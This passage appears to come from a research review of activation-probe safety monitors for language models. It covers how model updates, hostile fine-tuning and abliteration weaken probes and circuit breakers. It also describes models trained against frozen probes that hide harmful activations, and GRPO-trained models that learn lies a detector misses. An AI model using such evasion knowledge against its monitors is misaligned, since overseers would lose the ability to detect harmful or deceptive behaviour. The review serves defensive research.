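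The stored prompts should resemble the benign traffic the monitor will handle. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on the main test set rose by only about a sixth, but it flagged 2.2 times as many of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. A developer who checked only ordinary prompts would have missed that increase.

Using unlabelled live traffic to choose a new threshold is risky because the share of harmful requests can change. Shire and Kim tested a method that sets the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic, the method raised the threshold as if scores had drifted upwards, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

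The reference set also needs protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a few bad entries can change it a lot. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of the set, the reset monitor flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. The developer should restrict who can change the stored prompts and check them before each reset.

### Realigning the activations or refitting the probe

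If the ranking itself has worsened, the developer has to change either what the probe reads or the probe itself. Realignment keeps the probe and translates the new activations into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ close to the corresponding old activation h. The frozen probe then scores Ah′ instead of h′.

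Duan tried this in 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, but the actual scores exceeded that standard. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC and returned to 0.853 to 0.861, about the same as their original 0.855.

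The false-positive rate did not recover as reliably. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 update cases, keeping the old thresholds. A ridge map is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and a Procrustes map can rotate activations but not stretch them. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. AUROC was good throughout, even before the maps were applied.

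A map can preserve the ranking while getting the size of the scores slightly wrong. Suppose realignment multiplies every score in the worked example by 0.8. The texts stay in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged, but the false-positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If realignment instead left every score 0.3 too high, the rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. The fit minimises the average error over whole activations and gives no special weight to the few benign texts near the threshold.

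Errors in the mean and spread accounted for the Procrustes results to within a factor of 1.5. They explained the ridge results less well, so a ridge map may also change the shape of the distribution. With either method, a developer should reset the threshold after realigning the activations.

After an ordinary update, the safest repair is to refit the probe from scratch, if the labelled texts that trained the original are still available. A developer can usually reuse them, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Refitting changes the scale of the probe's scores, so the developer also needs to set a new threshold.

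### Probes that need less repair

Bakker and Louizos, of Qualcomm AI Research, try to make the probe less sensitive to updates from the start. They choose a few hundred texts as anchors and store the model's activations for them. For a new text, they calculate the angle between its activation and each anchor's. The probe takes this list of angles, called a relative representation, as input instead of the activation itself. With 300 anchors, the input is 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. The most successful version joins each text's activations from several layers into one vector before calculating the angles.

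An update may move all the activations in a similar way and leave the angles between them unchanged. Suppose the activation (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to an anchor at (1, 0). If an update rotates both by 30 degrees anticlockwise, the angle is still 45 degrees, but the score of an ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) falls from 1 to about 0.37.

Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, using LoRA and QLoRA. The table gives the range of average drops in AUROC across the four updates to each model.

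| Model | Ordinary probes | Anchored probes, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The six-layer probe lost much less than the ordinary ones, but the rotation argument doesn't explain why. That argument requires the developer to recompute the anchors' activations with the updated model, which did not reliably help the six-layer probe and in several cases made its losses larger. The one-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. An ordinary probe that reads all six layers would be a useful comparison.

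Anchored probes have a clearer advantage when a developer replaces one model with an unrelated one. An ordinary probe can't be used on the new model if its activations have a different length. Even when the lengths match, as they do for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ordinary probes transferred between the two models performed at chance on trivia questions. Anchored probes for unsafe answers kept most of their accuracy when transferred across six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On BeaverTails, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for probes trained and tested on the same model.

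Transfer to other model families was less reliable. On the same task, AUROC was 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these estimates are imprecise because the two models gave few unsafe answers. In their update tests, Bakker and Louizos measured how well the probe ranked examples but did not report how it performed with the threshold left unchanged, so an anchored probe may still need a new threshold after each update.

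### Would a trained signature last longer?

All these probe studies used ordinary models. No published study appears to have applied ordinary updates to a model trained with circuit breakers, RepBend or a triplet loss and then measured a frozen monitor's false-positive rate and recall.

A wide margin between harmful and benign scores should help the monitor keep working after an update. Suppose separation training raised the mean harmful score in the worked example from 2 to 6, and the developer set the threshold at 4. The monitor would flag about 98% of harmful texts and almost no benign ones. If an update then added 1.3 to every score, the false-positive rate would rise only to about 0.3%. If it subtracted 1.3, recall would fall to 76%, compared with 5% in the original example. This comparison assumes that the update shifts scores equally in models with and without separation training,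 but a signature that training has exaggerated might shift further.

The source of the signal is another reason for doubt. Lee and colleagues found that base models separated harmful prompts from benign ones with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, almost as well as their safety-trained successors (0.946 to 0.976). Ordinary probes therefore seem to depend mostly on distinctions the model learned from its pretraining data, which later fine-tuning is unlikely to remove. A circuit breaker, by contrast, can be trained in as few as 150 steps, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no retain loss or separation loss to maintain it. A developer who moves to a new base model has to train the circuit breaker again.

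The closest existing test is in *Gradient Immunity*. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a fixed component after a model's last layer to stop it learning from harmful examples. The component first finds directions that a set of known harmful activations hardly use. It then measures how much of a new activation lies in those directions:

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

W is a matrix that keeps only the part of h in the unused directions. If the harmful activations all lay along (1, 0), W would keep only the second number. The activation (5, 0) would then have a ratio of 0, and (3, 4) would have a ratio of 4/5. The component treats an activation as harmful if its ratio is below a threshold that the developer fixes before release.

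After fine-tuning on harmless data, the fixed threshold still blocked some harmful examples. This is only indirect evidence about trained signatures, because the component measures a separation that was already in the model. Huang and colleagues warn that small changes to the input can make the component ineffective. Their main experiments also updated only the last five layers.

To test this directly, researchers could take an ordinary model and a copy trained for separation, fit a probe to each, and set both thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. They would then fine-tune both models on the same harmless data and compare recall and false positives at the old thresholds, including on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Resetting the thresholds and comparing again would show whether separation training still helped the probe rank forbidden states above harmless ones, or had only delayed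 the need for recalibration.

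## Can hostile fine-tuning remove the trained safeguard?

A developer can reset the monitor's threshold after an ordinary update. Someone who downloads a model to make it answer harmful requests has no reason to reset the threshold and doesn't have to run the monitor at all. The developer can't recall downloaded copies either. For an open-weight release, the only remaining protection is whatever training has built into the weights.

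A hosted fine-tuning service gives the developer much more control. Customers submit training data, but the developer does the training, keeps the weights and runs the finished model. It can therefore screen the data, retest the model and keep a monitor running.

Hostile fine-tuning can restore the harmful behaviour, remove the signature, or both. If the behaviour returns in a downloaded copy, the safeguard has failed, even if the signature remains. On a hosted service, a monitor could still catch the harmful answers as long as the signature remained. Researchers have often tested whether the behaviour returns, but they have seldom checked whether the signature survives.

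### Circuit breakers under hostile fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B, then tried to recover it. Some attacks changed only the prompt, while others changed the activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, and an MT-Bench conversation score from before the attacks. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

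| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Of the eight methods, circuit breakers best balanced suppression with general ability. Prompt attacks recovered almost none of what they suppressed, but tampering recovered 40 of the 44 percentage points they had removed. A method's resistance to prompt attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to fine-tuning. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model could barely hold a conversation.

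*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering biological-threat material out of the pretraining data withstood fine-tuning much longer than circuit breaking did. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such material. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the fine-tuning text was harmless.

Combining filtering with circuit breakers helped in other ways. A filtered model can still use dangerous information in the prompt, and adding circuit breakers made it much less able to use it. The combination also resisted attacks on the activations better than either method alone, but it improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. Every defence, including the combination, failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt. Filtering also works only for harms that depend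 on knowledge a developer can leave out, which excludes harms such as writing a threatening letter.

Both of those studies measured knowledge. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether models would help with harmful requests. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, including the published circuit-breaker and triplet-loss versions of Llama-3-8B. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes results where the attack also badly damaged the model's general abilities. Without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

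The StrongREJECT judge graded harmfulness from 0 to 1. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to give in to a particular kind of prompt, was the strongest attack on 14 models and averaged 0.84. The other five kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.76 to 0.82, so blocking the strongest attack would help a defender little.

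After malicious attacks, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused about equally rarely, but the smaller model scored lower (0.76 against 0.84) because its answers were worse. Larger models offered no extra protection. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 under an attack that brought Llama-3-8B to 0.83.

In Llama-3-8B, the triplet loss defense reduced harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, the defended model averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model, although a second automatic judge rated it slightly less harmful (0.70 against 0.76). The circuit-broken model refused about as rarely as the undefended one after malicious tampering. Refusal rates alone could understate a circuit breaker's effect because it works by garbling answers, but garbled answers would not score above 0.74 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness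 score by 0.12, but it also reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%.

None of these studies tested RepBend or X-Boundary. Like circuit breakers, both methods make fairly small changes to a model that already has the harmful abilities, so they may well be just as easy to undo, but that is a guess.

Training against probes has a similar weakness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned four probe-trained models on 400 harmless conversations, which removed the safety of all four. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another, while the standard safety-trained Llama-3-8B stayed at 0.12. The probe-trained models started from a version without refusals, so all their safety came from a small LoRA update. Further training may have overridden that update, but nobody has tested this explanation.

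### Why a short test overstates durability

Suppose fine-tuning raises an undefended model's harmfulness score from 0 by 0.005 per step until it levels off at 0.5, and a defence slows this to 0.0005 per step. After 100 steps the undefended model scores 0.5 and the defended one 0.05, which looks like a tenfold reduction. After 1,000 steps both score 0.5, so the defence has only delayed the attack. A test that stopped at 100 steps would not show this.

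Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, looked for such delays. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, in separate runs at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run, which lasted three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps.

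All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. The average rise in StrongREJECT score was 0.372, but individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so some runs changed little. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did little to delay it.

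The table shows four of the less uniform results, all at the highest learning rate. Capability is average accuracy on four question-answering tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
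| VAA, Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA, which trains a model to stay safe when its weights change slightly, is the main exception. It kept Zephyr safe throughout, but even before the attack began, the defence had lowered the model's capability well below the undefended model's 0.664. On Qwen3, the attack produced a somewhat harmful model that had lost much of its ability. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, but Zephyr lost only a modest part of its ability.

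Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the limited attacks that the defences are trained against. A developer has to choose some limited threat, such as small changes to the weights or a few simulated steps of harmful fine-tuning. The attacker acts later and can keep fine-tuning until the weights have moved beyond anything the defence prepared for. This explanation fits the results, but each run used a single random seed and one dataset. The runs also lasted only three passes, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under longer training.

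The study did not include circuit breakers, RepBend or RepNoise. The evidence that circuit breakers fail comes from Che and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench*. In the tests by Che and colleagues, circuit breakers failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also found that a defence can work against a weak attack and fail against a stronger one. They tuned Booster, which penalises a model for learning quickly from a simulated harmful step, against an attack limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or more for every version of Booster they tested.

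Testing a safeguard against many attacks doesn't guarantee a reliable result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a safeguard called TAR and tested it against 26 fine-tuning attacks meant to recover biosecurity knowledge. The attacks typically ran for 500 steps. TAR did much better than earlier safeguards, but the paper acknowledged that its protection varied with the fine-tuning method and learning rate.

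### Attacks that skip fine-tuning, and ART

An attacker may not need to fine-tune, because the model often already has the harmful knowledge. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two known attacks that involve no further training. One, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress refusal. It raised the success rate on BeaverTails requests from 2% to 73% on Llama-3.1-8B protected by SEAM, a defense that tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage general ability. With TAR, another defense, the rate rose from 5% to 26%. These figures count a request as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked, so a single version would usually succeed less often.

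The proposed defence, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning), simulates the edit during training and changes the original weights so that the edited model is less likely to produce harmful text. A developer can use ART alone or add it to another defence. The table lists attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B from a separate test with a different judge.

| Defence | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
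| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helps against abliteration, the attack it simulates, but alone it does nothing against fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. The best combination of defences still let through 43% of fine-tuning attacks and 67% of abliteration attacks. RepNoise, the tested defence most similar to a circuit breaker, barely affected the fine-tuning attack. Kuo and colleagues did not test circuit breakers or RepBend, either alone or combined with ART.

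### Does the signature disappear?

In ordinary models, the signature seems to remain after fine-tuning removes most refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each. Afterwards the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the last token of 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts. In the later layers, the probes' AUROC was above 0.97, about the same as before the fine-tuning.

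Earlier work suggested the same. *NLSR* (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning left safe and unsafe instructions distinguishable in a model's hidden states. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that one kind of fine-tuning attack moved activations at right angles to the direction that marks harmfulness. Such a move can change behaviour without changing a probe's score along that direction. If the probe's weights are (1, 0) and an activation moves from (3, 1) to (3, 5), the score stays at 3, but the change in the second number may greatly affect later layers.

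Tian and colleagues refitted their probes, so they did not test a monitor already in use. Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on that. They found that harmful fine-tuning left an existing probe's ranking intact but its threshold in the wrong place. A developer who could reset the threshold might recover much of the monitor's accuracy.

Monitors that read the answer may be more vulnerable than those that read the prompt. Kuo and colleagues plotted the activations of a model with 1 billion parameters after abliteration. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts were clearly distinct before the model began to answer. After 128 tokens, those for successful attacks had moved towards the harmless ones. The model had refused every harmful request whose activations stayed distinct. The plots show only two dimensions, so a probe might still have told the groups apart. Abliteration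 also edits a model rather than fine-tuning it.

It is not yet known whether hostile fine-tuning removes trained signatures, because the studies that attacked circuit-broken or triplet-trained models scored the models' answers and did not check whether a monitor still worked. The two kinds of training might well fare differently. A circuit breaker's signature comes from disrupted processing, so fine-tuning that restores fluent harmful answers probably has to undo much of that disruption and so remove much of the signature. The ordinary signal that a probe could read before the circuit breaker was trained might then return. A separation objective can mark harmful activations without garbling the answer, so the mark could in principle remain even after fine-tuning removes the refusals. Researchers could test this by running the comparison suggested for ordinary updates, but using harmful fine-tuning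 data.

### What a hosted service can do

On a hosted service, the developer can also act before the behaviour returns, for example by screening the training data. *GradShield* (2026) filters out harmful examples during fine-tuning. In a test with lightly disguised harmful examples, the attack success rate was 7% with the filter and 100% without it, and the model learned its intended task equally well in both cases.

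Tian and colleagues found that general harmful examples damaged a coding model's refusals of malicious code more than harmful coding examples did, so checking only that the data's subject looks safe would not be enough. Their defence, SafeHold, leaves the customer's data unchanged and adds two terms to the training objective. One keeps the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer close to the original model's on eight fixed safety examples, and the other trains it to complete the refusals. This lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and the model refused only 2.7% of XSTest's harmless prompts. SafeHold works only when the developer controls the training, so it cannot protect an open-weight release.

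The second term addresses a failure that also matters for monitoring. Tian and colleagues tested a model on 110 harmful requests after one harmful fine-tuning run. In 83 cases, it began to refuse and then gave harmful content. This happened in 22 of the 32 cases where the initial probability of refusal was above 90%. A monitor that treated a likely refusal as a sign of safety would have let those answers through, so the developer needs to keep reading a customised model's activations until the answer ends.

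## What happens when a model is trained against its own monitor?

Even without an attacker, a developer can ruin a monitor by using its scores to train the model. The score may fall while the behaviour remains, leaving the developer unable to detect it. The method is appealing because ordinary safety training rewards answers that look acceptable, and a capable model may learn to produce them without becoming any safer. A probe can sometimes distinguish a lie from an honest denial when the text alone doesn't reveal the difference, so penalising the probe's score might change behaviour that text-based training misses. Separation losses also reshape activations, but here the training target is the monitor's own score.

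### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and no constant term, so its score is the activation's first number. A harmful answer has the activation (2, 1) and a harmless one has (−2, 1). Training penalises any score above −1.

Training can lower the penalty by making the model write the harmless answer instead. It can also change the weights so that every activation shifts three units to the left while the model still writes the harmful answer. The harmful activation is then (−1, 1) and the harmless one (−5, 1). The penalty is zero, and the text can stay the same if later layers adjust to the shift. The two activations are as far apart as before, so AUROC stays at 1, but a monitor with its threshold at 0 now misses the harmful answer.

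The penalty does not specifically favour changing the behaviour. For a linear probe, the slope of the penalty with respect to the activation is the probe's weight vector, whatever the text is about. Training therefore pushes activations back along that one direction, and whether the behaviour changes depends on which adjustment to the weights is easiest. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that a model could rotate a penalised concept into another direction or spread it out. This is more likely if the model's main task still rewards using the concept.

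A new probe can still find a signal that has shifted or rotated. It would be worse if harmful and harmless activations merged, because no probe could then separate them.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests these possibilities by using probe scores as the only safety signal. To study harmfulness, the researchers started from two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral-7B, which had no safety training, and a Llama-3-8B whose refusals they had removed by abliteration. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails. At each training step the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and a probe at layer 19 scored every token. The model's loss was

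loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

where z is the probe's score. This is a hinge loss. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5, one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing, so training stops pushing on tokens that are safely on the benign side. The KL term, which the researchers call an anchor, limits changes in the model's output on ordinary instructions. They set β to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama and trained LoRA adapters for 50 steps.

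They also tried a detector with 16 probes, which flags a token if any probe flags it. The model's loss then sums the hinge terms of all 16. The version they studied most closely first passes the activation through a small nonlinear layer.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness, graded by the StrongREJECT judge, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe. The activations had moved much as in the example above, so scores for harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary, though the two groups were still separate.

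After each change to the model, the researchers ran the labelled answers through it again and trained the probe further, so the probe tracked this movement. In the example, the boundary would move to −3 and the harmful answer would incur its original penalty again, so shifting all the activations together would not lower the loss for good. A lasting reduction requires answers with activations like those of harmless text, which the model can produce by writing harmless text or by representing harmful text as if it were harmless.

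The table reports harmfulness on 40 requests from ClearHarm, which was not used in training. A third setup, which fitted a new probe from scratch after every step, gave broadly similar results to updating the existing probe.

| Model and training | Direct request | Optimised suffix | Answer begun by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
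| Mistral-7B, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B with its normal safety training | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

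Updating clearly made the difference. The figures for attacks deserve less weight, because the attacks did not adapt to the defence. The optimised suffix is an especially weak test, because it made both original models less harmful than a direct request did. The attack that supplies the start of the answer is more informative, and the probe-trained Llama did much better against it than the version with normal safety training.

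Abliteration also had little effect on the models trained against updated probes. Their harmfulness changed by −0.03 to +0.07, while the normally trained Llama's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. This makes sense because abliteration works by suppressing refusals, and these models seldom refuse. But a little fine-tuning on harmless conversations was enough to undo their safety, as the previous section described.

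### Low harmfulness without refusals

A probe's score rewards the absence of harmful activations, whether or not the answer is good. At the checkpoints the researchers selected for the updated probes, the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a program whose important steps called functions that don't exist.

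A large share of the responses, particularly on Mistral, were disrupted text, such as endless repetition or a list of bare numbers. The method had unintentionally reproduced part of the circuit breaker's effect. This is a poor result for users, and some responses were worse than gibberish. One reply to a request about driving someone to suicide called it a wonderful topic before giving ordinary advice on supporting a person at risk.

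The models kept most of their general ability. The researchers chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original average on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Llama's instruction-following score still fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with either updated detector. The models refused at most 6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but that test isn't designed to count garbled answers.

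Training against dishonesty worked more cleanly. The experiment applied updated probes at 16 layers of Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering. Honesty was measured on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked plainly. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear probes, and the text stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model objected that the animal was real.

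The 0.75 score is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same MASK prompts they report results on. With 100 prompts, chance can easily shift a score by five points. The general-ability tests also wouldn't show whether the model had become reluctant to write fiction or argue one side of a debate, tasks that require saying things it represents as false.

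### Whether a new probe still works

After training with updated probes, refitted linear probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless activations about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. For dishonesty, AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally.

Refitted probes did about as well on models that had evaded a frozen linear probe as on models trained against a probe that was updated during training. On Mistral, their AUROC was 0.88 with the frozen probe and 0.87 with the updated one, and on Llama it was 0.90 with both. A good refitted AUROC therefore shows that the signal is still there, but not whether training changed the behaviour, which a developer has to measure separately.

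The test also used answers written before training began, so it shows only that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from benign text when reading. Detecting harm in what the model now writes would be stronger evidence. One refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but on a live service such scores would make a false alarm more likely.

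An AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 is also modest. If scores for the two classes followed normal curves of equal width, it would correspond to a recall of only about 20% to 30% at a 1% false-positive rate. The honesty probes look far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 even on a separate set of lies, told in a game, that was not used to fit them. They did much worse on MASK, where the AUROC was 0.73 for the original model's probe and 0.72 or 0.69 after training. Training against a detector that detected MASK's lies this poorly still made the model more honest on MASK, which is more encouraging for training than for monitoring.

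### Choosing answers or pushing on activations

The method above passes the training signal through the probe, using the probe's weights to calculate each update. A developer can instead use the probe to choose between finished answers, then train the model on those choices. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared the two approaches by having Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training, reply to toxic online comments.

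The first approach used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the replies that the probe scored as least and most toxic formed the pair. A comparison run used an ordinary text classifier to select the pairs instead. In the table, a "held-out" probe is one that was fitted on separate data before training and never used to choose replies.

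| Judge of the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's replies were toxic 23% of the time. Surprisingly, training on the text classifier's choices damaged the probes more than training on the probes' own choices did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to satisfy a probe favors keeping the features the probe reads. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because they ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four replies.

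In their second approach, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments while penalising a frozen probe's toxicity estimate. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes used in training had a somewhat lower AUROC with the penalty (0.942 to 0.958) than without it (0.974), while refitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz speculate that the model could partly evade the probes because the penalty acted directly on its activations, whereas DPO favoured keeping the features that separate toxic from harmless replies.

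This fits the harmfulness results, with one reservation. Wehner and Fritz conclude from an AUROC of at least 0.977 that DPO did not lead the model to evade its training probes. But AUROC would also have stayed high if all the scores had dropped together, as they did with the frozen harmfulness probes. Ruling out the same failure here would require recall and false positives at the original threshold.

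### Lie detectors in preference learning

Training on a detector's choices can still go badly wrong. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a plausible way for a company to save money on human labelling. Cheap labellers judge most answers and tend to prefer pleasing lies that they don't recognise as lies. A lie detector flags suspicious answers for expensive reviewers, who recognise lies and reject them.

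They simulated this with 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, fitted to 5% of the data. A truthful answer had a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Simulated labellers turned these rewards into preferences, choosing answer A over answer B with probability

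e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time. By this formula, a detected lie should beat the truth about 12% of the time, though Cundy and Gleave give 5%.

They trained Llama on the resulting preferences using either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For GRPO, a second model trained on the preferences scored the answers.

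How often the models lied depended heavily on the detector's recall, the share of lies it caught. Models trained with GRPO lied in only 8% of answers when recall was 95%. When recall was below about 70%, they lied in more than 85% of answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. DPO never led to such frequent lying, and its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall.

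The GRPO models must have favoured lies that the detector was likely to miss. If a detector with recall r caught lies at random, the average reward for lying would be 2(1 − r) − r, or 2 − 3r, which exceeds the reward of 1 for honesty only when r is below one third. Yet the models lied even when recall was around twice that. GRPO makes it easier for a model to find lies the detector misses because it trains the model on the scores of its own answers, while DPO uses a fixed pair of answers for each prompt.

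The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. At a recall of about 70%, a strong penalty brought the rate of deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference. The penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, so it helps only if the reference model is honest.

Those two levels of recall came from the same detector at different thresholds. Recall was about 68% with 0.1% false positives and about 91% with 1%. That tenfold increase in false positives was enough to change the resulting models from mostly deceptive to mostly honest. A 1% rate might be impractical on a live service, but during labelling a false positive only leads to an extra review, so a developer can use a more sensitive threshold in training than in deployment.

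In these experiments, the detector always read the original model's activations, even when scoring text written by the trained model. The trained model therefore couldn't evade it by changing its own activations, only by writing differently. The evasion was also incomplete. One GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the detection threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

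### Rewards from a frozen copy

Models trained with reinforcement learning have learned to evade ordinary linear probes used against them, although Wehner and Fritz cite work in which some other probe designs held up. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire avoid part of the problem by applying their probes to a frozen copy of the original model, as Cundy and Gleave did.

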